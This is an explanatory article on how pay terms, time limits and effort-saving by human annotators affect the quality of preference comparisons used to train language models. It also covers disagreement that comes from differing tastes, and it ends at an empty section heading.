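# Annotator incentives and the quality of human preference data used to train language models

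## How preference comparisons are collected and paid for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to give responses that people prefer. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is different from answering questions well. Nobody has managed to define a good answer as a formula that a computer can optimize, but people can read two answers and pick the better one, usually far more easily than they could write a good answer themselves. Developers therefore collect large numbers of these choices, called preference comparisons, and train the model on them.

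Annotators, the people who make the comparisons, mostly do it for money, often under time pressure and with their work audited. In the datasets behind the first well-known RLHF models, two annotators comparing the same pair of responses disagreed about which was better in about 23% to 37% of cases. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness encouraged by the terms of the work, and some may have nothing to do with incentives. How much comes from each matters to anyone who buys the data, because a better pay rule doesn't resolve honest differences in taste.

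### From one comparison to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring. Another leaves out when they met but includes his nerves and the plan to cycle there. An annotator shown such a pair has to choose the better summary. OpenAI gave annotators a list of six qualities to consider, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and warned them that there was no fixed rule for weighing one against another.

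Stiennon and colleagues had annotators record each choice on a nine-point scale, running from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also asked annotators at Anthropic how strong each preference was, then dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as plain wins and losses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank four to nine responses at once for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In each case, the training data end up as a prompt, a winner and a loser, without most of the information about how unsure the annotator was.

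Next the developer fits a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model links those numbers to people's choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it in this form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

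Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the score. The right-hand side equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂. Adding ten points to every score would not change this value, because it depends only on the difference.

If the reward model currently gives the two beach summaries scores of 1.5 and 0.5, then Δ is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring summary is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. If the annotator picked the higher-scoring summary, this loss is 0.31, and training widens the score gap by an amount proportional to 0.27. If the annotator picked the other summary, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73, nearly three times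 as much. Over many similar pairs, these corrections cancel out if annotators pick the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time, and the gap stays at 1.

The formula has no term for why the other 27 choices went the other way. Liu and colleagues point out that developers who train on comparisons like this assume, mostly without noticing, that each label accurately samples what people prefer. A model can fit the labels well whether or not that assumption holds. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities from their helpfulness reward model matched the observed choices very closely, but their own crowd workers had made those choices, so the match shows that the model had learned how crowd workers choose.

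In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score higher. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the output drifts from the starting model's, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model applies whatever habits it learned from the annotators' comparisons to text that no annotator has seen.

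Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities for the two responses, relative to the starting model's. The developer trains on the same pairs as before, including any that were carelessly labeled.

### Who does the comparing, and on what terms

Stiennon and colleagues hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale AI and Lionbridge. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison, but kept only annotators who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, screened partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

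For Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues paid some annotators by the hour on Upwork and others by the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small jobs. The two sites had similar numbers of regular workers, but Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons. The researchers attributed this to those workers choosing to do more work and to a pay structure that "incentivized quicker conversations". Quicker conversations were not necessarily worse, and Anthropic kept using both sites, but the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations where they could pay by the hour.

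Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to a notice on its site, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers mostly buy the data from vendors, who recruit and manage the contractors. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and a description of how it was collected, and that outsiders don't know how the latest models balance human comparisons against AI-generated ones. Evidence about current pay therefore comes largely from vendors' pages, job advertisements, journalists and a union survey.

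Some vendors pay per item. Mindrift, for example, pays a fixed price per task and quotes hourly figures only as a guide to how it set the price. In its example, two people work on a project quoted at $30 an hour, and one finishes ten tasks in an hour while the other finishes three. If the price assumes five tasks an hour, each task pays $6, so the two earn $60 and $18. Mindrift pays nothing for a task that fails its quality check or expires before submission.

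Hourly pay is also common, often with additional rewards. DataAnnotation (2025) offers a starting rate of $20 or $40 an hour depending on background, and more for "the volume and quality of your work". Outlier, Scale AI's contractor platform, pays $10 to $50 an hour, or by the task, with additional rewards on some projects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers. Nearly two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and its respondents may not be typical.

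Many projects limit the time for each task, so an hourly rate can amount to a price per task. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes Outlier advertisements in the UK that warn of lower rates during "project overtime phases". bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist, working for a leading AI lab through a broker, whose client slashed the time for each task and withheld pay for any task that ran over. At $30 an hour with a ten-minute limit, a task pays at most $5. An annotator who reads for an eleventh minute earns nothing for it, or loses the whole $5 if the client withholds pay for late tasks. Data workers' complaints of time pressure don't show how often they cut corners because of it. Hourly pay without a time limit removes the reward for rushing, but it pays annotators for time at the desk whether or not they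 are reading.

Credentialed experts earn much more. Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* puts Mercor's average at $105 an hour, with up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for generalists. Mercor's contractors have to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, which the company has caught some of them doing. These rates are for AI training work in general, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the experts' time goes into comparing responses. Much of their job is inventing problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correcting its answer, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister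 på att träna AI*. But some of the work does involve comparisons. A DataAnnotation advertisement for finance experts, at $50 to $100 or more an hour, lists ranking model outputs among the duties and asks for consistent "quality and throughput".

Ordinary users also make comparisons for free. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two responses and asked them to choose, and the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is built around such choices, with an option to declare a tie. Lambert writes that companies vary in whether they train on these votes or only use them to rank models. Users have no quota to meet, but those who want to get on with the conversation presumably have little reason to read both responses closely.

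The designer wants annotators to read both responses and report which is better by the standard in the instructions. Annotators are paid for approved tasks, or for hours logged within the time limits, with bonuses for volume and for passing the vendor's checks. Careful reading takes time and effort, and it raises their pay only if somebody can tell a careful choice from a guess. On a single comparison usually nobody can, because there is no answer key and a guess picks the better response half the time. Liu and colleagues treat this arrangement as what economists call moral hazard, where one party pays for effort it cannot observe.

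### How often annotators agree

Without an answer key, developers often check people against each other. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer on the same item. Raw agreement is the plain percentage, and it needs some care, since two people flipping coins will agree on half of all two-way comparisons. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha allow for this. Details differ, but the basic form is:

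(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect agreement. With chance agreement at 50%, raw agreement of 73% becomes 0.46, so the two figures can give quite different impressions of the same work. When Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) coded how research papers describe their annotation for *Who Annotates in NLP?*, they agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, for an average alpha of 0.585. Their audit then covered 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that papers often leave out both agreement figures and pay. Neither raw agreement nor alpha measures accuracy, since annotators who all pick the longer response without reading anything would agree perfectly.

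The early RLHF papers published raw agreement rates. The figures below date from 2020 and 2022 and describe small, specific workforces. The last column shows agreement after the correction above, with chance agreement set at 50%.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | annotators with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| | researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
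| | annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | training annotators with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | a separate, unscreened group with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | crowd workers with researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement rate poor. It rests on about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were an unrepresentative sample. They had chosen their workers for good writing and let them interpret "helpful" for themselves. OpenAI had selected its annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, which probably explains some of the gap between 63% and 77%, and the tasks also differed. Selection can't explain the whole gap, though, because the InstructGPT annotators who faced no screening test agreed with each other more often than those who did.

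The row for OpenAI's researchers seems the most informative. They presumably had no quota or piece rate and knew the task as well as anyone, yet they disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually bought only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

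Annotators may disagree because their preferences differ or because they are careless, and an agreement rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose every annotator reads carefully and people are split 84 to 16 on every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. Now suppose all careful readers would pick the same response, but annotators read only 68% of the pairs and flip a coin on the other 32%, which is how Liu and colleagues model careless work. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.68² + (1 − 0.68²)/2, which is also 73%.

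Annotators continued to disagree in later public datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and there are three main explanations. One is that annotators guess or take shortcuts on some comparisons to save effort, because they earn more by working fast. Another is that they read carefully but want different things from a response. The third is that they often have no settled opinion about the pair, or lack the knowledge to judge it, and choose anyway because the task requires an answer.

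## The view that annotators save effort because they are paid to be fast

Suppose a client pays $0.60 per comparison. An annotator who spends four minutes on each one, reading both responses carefully, finishes 15 in an hour and earns $9. Another annotator skims for a minute per comparison, finishes 60 and earns $36. If the client can't tell careful answers from hasty ones, the second annotator earns four times as much for worse work.

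Few annotators who skim would skim every comparison. Someone who reads carefully on 60% of comparisons and skims the rest averages 2.8 minutes each and earns about $12.86 an hour, 43% more than by reading everything. The incentive to skim also grows with the share already skimmed. Going from skimming none to skimming a tenth adds 73 cents an hour, while going from nine tenths to all of them adds more than $8. These figures assume a steady supply of tasks. When a project runs short, working faster gives an annotator more free time instead of more money.

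A higher price per comparison wouldn't help by itself. At $1.20, the careful annotator earns $18 an hour and the skimmer $72, so skimming still pays four times as much and the gap in dollars is wider. Paying only for right answers wouldn't be enough either. Even if the client knew every right answer and the careful annotator never made a mistake, someone guessing on 60 comparisons would get about 30 right and earn $18 at the original $0.60 each, twice the careful annotator's $9.

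### What a reward for volume does to accuracy

Moral hazard, the problem of paying for effort that one can't observe, doesn't require dishonesty. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume bad intentions, and they list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of poor labels. They write the annotator's payoff as

U = G(w) − E(η)

where w is the pay, G(w) is how much the annotator values it, and E(η) is the cost of the effort. The symbol η stands for the commitment level, the share of comparisons that the annotator judges with care. Effort costs more as η rises, and they expect the last few points to be the most expensive, so that going from 95% to 96% is harder than an equal step lower down. If the pay doesn't depend on η at all, the annotator does best by choosing η = 0.

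That explains why annotators might do too little, but it takes a further argument to show that a reward can make their work worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs in which the employer can measure only part of the work. If a factory pays by the piece and can count pieces more easily than it can judge them, workers may produce more pieces of lower quality. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill what the test covers. Incentive pay motivates people to work harder, but it also shifts their attention toward the duties the employer measures.

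Their model gives a formula for how strongly to reward the measured part. Call volume task 1 and accuracy task 2, and suppose that the client can't measure accuracy at all. If the best arrangement involves some effort on both, the best bonus rate for volume is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what the client gains from a little more effort on volume, and B₂ is the same for accuracy. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort on accuracy rises with effort on each task, and their ratio is how much effort on accuracy the worker drops for each extra unit of effort on volume. The expression is therefore the value of the added volume minus the value of the lost accuracy. It can be negative even when the client wants more volume, and a bonus for speed then does net harm.

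Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out an extreme case in which the worker can move effort freely between the two tasks and the result is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured one. Any bonus then leads the worker to put all their effort into the measured task. Among contracts that pay a base amount plus a rate for measured output, the best is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

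Preference comparison seems close to this case. A client can count comparisons exactly, can barely observe the accuracy of any one of them, and has little use for labels made without reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers seldom use piece rates, and that those who do often monitor quality closely. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, but that doesn't work here because the same annotator controls both the speed and the care of each comparison.

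The argument for a fixed wage depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people don't mind working up to some limit, and that within this limit they will divide their effort as the employer asks. Under this assumption, an annotator on a plain hourly wage reads at a comfortable pace, as instructed. The payoff that Liu and colleagues use has no such limit, so an annotator on a flat wage with no checks doesn't read at all (η = 0). Real annotators are presumably somewhere in between, depending on how tedious the work is. Anthropic found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from hourly contractors than from workers paid by the task, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption, but the contractors came from a different site and may have differed in other ways.

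### Saving mental effort when speed earns nothing

Survey researchers studied a similar problem long before language models were trained on preferences. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, restates a theory he put forward in 1991. Answering a question well takes four steps: working out what it means, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgment, and finding the option that matches. Over a long questionnaire this is a lot of work, and some people start settling for answers that are good enough, which Krosnick calls satisficing. In the weak form people go through all four steps less carefully, while in the strong form they skip the search and the judgment and choose whatever looks reasonable or pick at random.

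Satisficing is more likely when the task is hard, when the person is less able to do it, and when motivation is low, for instance because of fatigue or doubt that the survey will be useful. The same conditions can apply to an annotator who is comparing two long answers about tax law, late in the day, for a client the vendor won't name.

Much of the evidence comes from how the order of a survey's options affects people's answers. Someone who satisfices may stop at the first acceptable option in a written list, so options near the top should be chosen more often. Krosnick reports that all the order effects found in studies of written lists of categories went in this direction. The effect was stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, and in one early study it grew as the questions became harder and the respondents more tired. Some results don't fit so well. People who were less certain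 of their opinions didn't show larger order effects, and on rating scales the effects didn't grow toward the end of the questionnaire.

Krosnick's theory doesn't depend on pay. Some people answer surveys because they find it hard to refuse, or because a course requires it, and they satisfice anyway. So annotators have two reasons to cut corners, to earn more by working faster and to avoid mental effort, and an hourly wage removes only the financial one.

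Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, applied these ideas to paid annotation. They recruited 917 people on Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants, and gave them a fixed hourly wage to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person one of five task layouts. In one, annotators judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same tweets for offensive language, and another reversed the order. Annotators marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that question came first, and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. A single screen with boxes for both labels produced the lowest rates, 51.6% for offensive language and 26.8% for hate speech.

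Random assignment shows that the layout changed the annotators' answers, and Kern and colleagues found that it also changed the models they trained on those answers. They suggest that tired annotators may have done worse on the second round. Tiredness among people paid by the hour would fit satisficing better than rushing to earn more at piece rates. But the experiment doesn't show that reduced effort was the cause. Judging 50 tweets for hate speech first may change what a person counts as merely offensive, even if they are just as careful, and there was no answer key to show which layout gave the better labels.

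### Two formulas for a half-committed annotator

Liu and colleagues turned effort-saving into a simple probability model. With probability η, the annotator judges a comparison with care and picks response 1 with probability p, the chance that a careful reader would pick it. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. The chance of choosing response 1 is then

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

If careful readers pick response 1 with probability p = 0.8 and η is 0.6, the chance that an annotator picks it falls to 0.68. The formula equals p when η = 1, and every label is a coin flip when η = 0.

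Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a second version, which alters the Bradley-Terry model directly. They multiply the difference in scores by the commitment level before turning it into a probability:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηΔ))

Here Δ is the true score of response 1 minus that of response 2, and η is a multiplier between 0 and 1 rather than a share of comparisons. Lowering η flattens the curve that links scores to choices, so a given difference in quality has less effect on which response the annotator picks.

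The two versions give nearly the same results on close comparisons but differ on obvious ones. The table shows the chance of choosing the better response when η is 0.6 in each formula.

| Careful reader | Coin flip on 40% of comparisons | Flattened curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

An annotator who flips coins gets even the easiest comparisons wrong about a fifth of the time, because a coin flip doesn't depend on how bad the worse response is. An annotator on the flattened curve still catches most of the glaring mistakes but misses the subtle ones. Flipping coins resembles Krosnick's strong satisficing, and the flattened curve resembles the weak form, in which people read everything but not very well. An annotator who skims will therefore pass most checks that use easy questions.

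Both formulas hold η constant across comparisons, which Liu and colleagues call a simplification. Satisficing theory gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because it predicts that annotators take more shortcuts on harder pairs, which are often the ones where a developer most needs a careful judgment.

### Shortcuts are different from coin flips

A more serious weakness is the assumption that annotators who want to avoid reading will choose at random. Picking the response that is longer, has tidier headings or sounds more confident is just as quick. These rules are also safer for the annotator. Krosnick notes that people who satisfice look for an answer they can defend if necessary, and calling a response more thorough is a better defense than admitting to a random choice. If longer responses are better more often than not, picking them will also do better than chance on the client's checks.

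Choosing at random and choosing the longer response produce different errors. Suppose the shorter response in a pair is better, and careful readers choose it 80% of the time. If annotators read 60% of such pairs and choose at random on the rest, they choose the shorter response 68% of the time, so the majority is still right. If they instead choose the longer response whenever they don't read, they choose the shorter one only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), and the majority is wrong. Random choices pull preferences toward an even split without reversing them. A shared shortcut consistently favors a certain kind of response, so collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't average out the error.

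Shortcuts can also make careless work look consistent. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* reports an experiment with university students and users of a paid-survey website, in which satisficing raised the statistics researchers use to show that a questionnaire measures something consistently. Annotators who all pick the longer response would likewise agree with each other more than careful readers with different tastes would.

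Researchers have found people relying on surface features when they judge model outputs, though it is often hard to say whether they did so to save effort. In an early experiment on tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the texts, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as a standard of comparison.

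The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the text sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in texts written to sound unsure than in ordinary texts, but the researchers' own check found fewer, apparently because the unsure texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers may sound more assertive.

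These crowd workers were paying attention. In the same project, Hosking and colleagues planted responses that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators rated them lower than the genuine response over 97% of the time. Anyone who reads a few lines can spot a response about the wrong topic, but finding a false date means looking it up. The annotators may have skipped that to save effort, or they may not have known enough to suspect the date. Either explanation fits the level of agreement when several people marked the same outputs, which was 0.94 (on a chance-corrected scale) about whether a response refused the request and 0.64 about whether it contained factual errors.

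de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what annotators read before they chose. They took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and blurred the text, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to see them. They paid 300 Prolific workers $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons, a fixed fee that rewards finishing early. The workers lingered on about 55% of the words in the responses. Some of the rest were words like "the", which nobody lingers on, but the skipped words clustered toward the ends of responses, and workers skipped more in the response they went on to reject. De Langis and colleagues call this cognitive economy. It looks like weak satisficing, in that people read until they felt they knew the answer and then stopped. Strong satisficing was rare, at least in front of a mouse tracker. Workers looked at less than a tenth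 of the words in only 1.9% of comparisons, and some of those may have been accidental clicks.

Other results from the same experiment count against at least simple forms of the effort-saving explanation. Workers showed no tendency to pick the first response or the second, although survey research suggests they might favor the first. Pairs of workers who agreed had looked at 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. Workers who disagreed had also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 for those who agreed. If haste caused most of the disagreement, the faster readers should have disagreed more. Harder comparisons probably both slowed workers down and led them to disagree. However, agreement doesn't show that workers judged accurately, because workers who all stop halfway through a response will all miss the same mistake at the end.

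Judging by length is the shortcut people mention most often. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, even where they were no better on the criteria that matter for patient safety. Preferences and safety scores went in opposite directions for both short and long cases. A length shortcut would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the judges read every word and liked thoroughness.

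Annotators sometimes show a preference that looks like a shortcut because the client asked for it. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, annotators should mark one of two correct answers as better if it is significantly clearer or better formatted, and as much better if the differences in readability and formatting are major. An annotator who follows these rules will favor well-formatted answers. The annotator is taking a shortcut only if they judge the formatting without checking whether the answers are correct.

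A quick judgment isn't necessarily a bad one, either. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing attorneys to assess legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys scored some documents against detailed checklists and compared others in pairs. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring and recovered the intended order much better, though individual comparisons matched that order only about 67% of the time. Many of these attorneys volunteered their time, so piece rates are an unlikely reason for the misses. Some misses may have occurred because a prompt that asks for worse work doesn't always produce it. Yang and colleagues also warn that judges may agree with each other because they respond to the same surface cues, so high agreement wouldn't prove that even these attorneys judged well.

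### What should happen if effort-saving is the cause

If annotators make careless choices because of how clients pay them, changing the pay terms should change the labels. Paying by the hour instead of per comparison, without a time limit or a volume bonus, should make annotators slower and more accurate. Paying more per comparison should do little by itself, though it might help where careless annotators risk losing the work, because they would have more income to lose.

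Checks should help when annotators' pay depends on them and annotators who skim tend to fail them. Annotators who know that a bonus depends on hidden test questions should do better than annotators who get the same pay but aren't tested. The improvement should extend to comparisons that aren't tests, unless annotators can recognize the tests. There is a separate body of theory on how to set such bonuses.

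Time limits should reduce quality most on long and difficult pairs, which take the longest to read carefully. Under a tight limit, choices should depend more on features that an annotator can see at a glance, such as length and formatting, and more mistakes near the end of a response should go unnoticed. Longer limits should reverse this, but only for annotators who don't lose money by using the extra time.

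Disagreement should also shrink as annotators' terms of work improve, at least where they had been guessing. Where they had all used the same shortcut, disagreement could rise, because they would start reading the responses and find that their preferences differ. If annotators with plenty of time, a good hourly wage and real checks on their work still disagree on a quarter of the pairs, as OpenAI's own researchers did, saving effort can't be the main reason for their disagreement.

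## The view that annotators disagree because their preferences differ

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of disagreement from which a developer can learn what people want. A user asks a language model whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two annotators who read every word of both may still disagree, because one wants guidance and prefers the longer response while the other wants a quick answer.

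Researchers who study annotated text call such differences human label variation. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish it from annotation errors, such as sloppy work or misread instructions, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself.) Variation comes from ambiguous tasks and differing values, and they think developers shouldn't try to remove it. A preference dataset is supposed to record what people value, but if three annotators prefer one response and a fourth prefers another, a dataset that records only the majority's choice omits the fourth annotator's preference.

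### How often annotators divide, and over what

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated the two responses in each pair separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the ratings as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

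A pair counted as diverging if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

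To find out why the annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list the same way, and they agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
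|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities of the model | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt is one that people can reasonably read in different ways. For example, when two models were told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Disagreements about refusals are more common in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contains many requests that a model might decline.

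Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. The verbosity figures count against the idea that all annotators save effort by picking the longer response, because they would then never disagree about length. They could still disagree if some took that shortcut and others read both responses.

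### What developers should do with a divided pair

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't show that people are split. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators had agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they had agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on pairs where preferences diverged, and 1.34 on those with significant preferences in both directions. The model's scores for strongly divided pairs were therefore closer to those for a clear win than a tie. Training on every individual label didn't fix the problem.

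They instead predict an average reward for each response and a spread, which represents how much people differ about it. Suppose one response beats another by 0.3 points on average, and a gap of less than 0.5 counts as a tie. If the gap varies little from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 74% of people call it a tie and almost nobody prefers the lower-scoring response. If the standard deviation is 1.5, about 45% prefer the higher-scoring response, 30% prefer the lower, and 26% call it a tie. The developer might use the pair as it is in the first case, and in the second might remove it or teach the model to ask what the user wants.

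These models picked the annotators' preferred response 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2, about as often as ordinary Bradley-Terry models did. They were better at identifying pairs that divided annotators. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided one, so guessing scores 0.5. The new models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while Bradley-Terry models trained on aggregated labels scored 0.458 and 0.482. A variant that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable detection.

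The spread can't be recovered from a record of winners alone, because doubling all of a model's averages and spreads leaves its predicted win probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) analyzes this kind of ambiguity and resolves it by adding two "anchors" to the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues could determine the scale because their annotators had also recorded ties and the strength of each preference.

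Evaluation has a similar problem. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, compared with 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed. When annotators were divided over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge usually chose the response that complied. A model designed to refuse whenever some people think it should will therefore lose points for refusing.

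Xu and colleagues want dataset makers to release each annotator's labels, recruit annotators the way pollsters recruit a representative sample, and collect ratings as well as comparisons. Individual labels would also let developers model each annotator. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 works on disagreement, describes a shift towards this kind of modeling. Older methods assume each item has one hidden right answer and treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators, while newer ones learn to predict what each annotator would choose. Xu and Jurgens also warn against relying on demographics, because on many tasks gender, race or age does little to explain how a particular person labels.

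Many dataset makers still filter out disagreement. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) brought in two more annotators if the first three disagreed strongly, then kept the three ratings that agreed most. Their vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and the researchers dropped another 10% or so of the samples, whose remaining ratings were too far apart. In all, they and the vendor discarded about half of the annotations, and weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. The researchers acknowledged that some of the differences could reflect individual preferences. Three of them later joined Zhang in studying the disagreements that this filtering had removed.

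The higher kappa is weak evidence of better data, since keeping the three closest ratings out of five raises agreement even if all five people are guessing. Pursuing high agreement can also make a dataset less suited to its purpose. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the example of a project that classified television shows by violence. The researchers wrote rules strict enough for their coders to agree, but those rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

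Kraus and Kroll take a middle position. When annotators disagree about how often a name appears in a document, somebody has miscounted, but when they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences. Tired or distracted annotators make mistakes on subjective tasks too, so a developer can't assume that all disagreement on those tasks is meaningful. Preference comparisons are especially awkward because a single pair can involve both kinds of question. For instance, one response may have a false date and the other a tone that some people dislike.

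### Two responses nearly always differ in length

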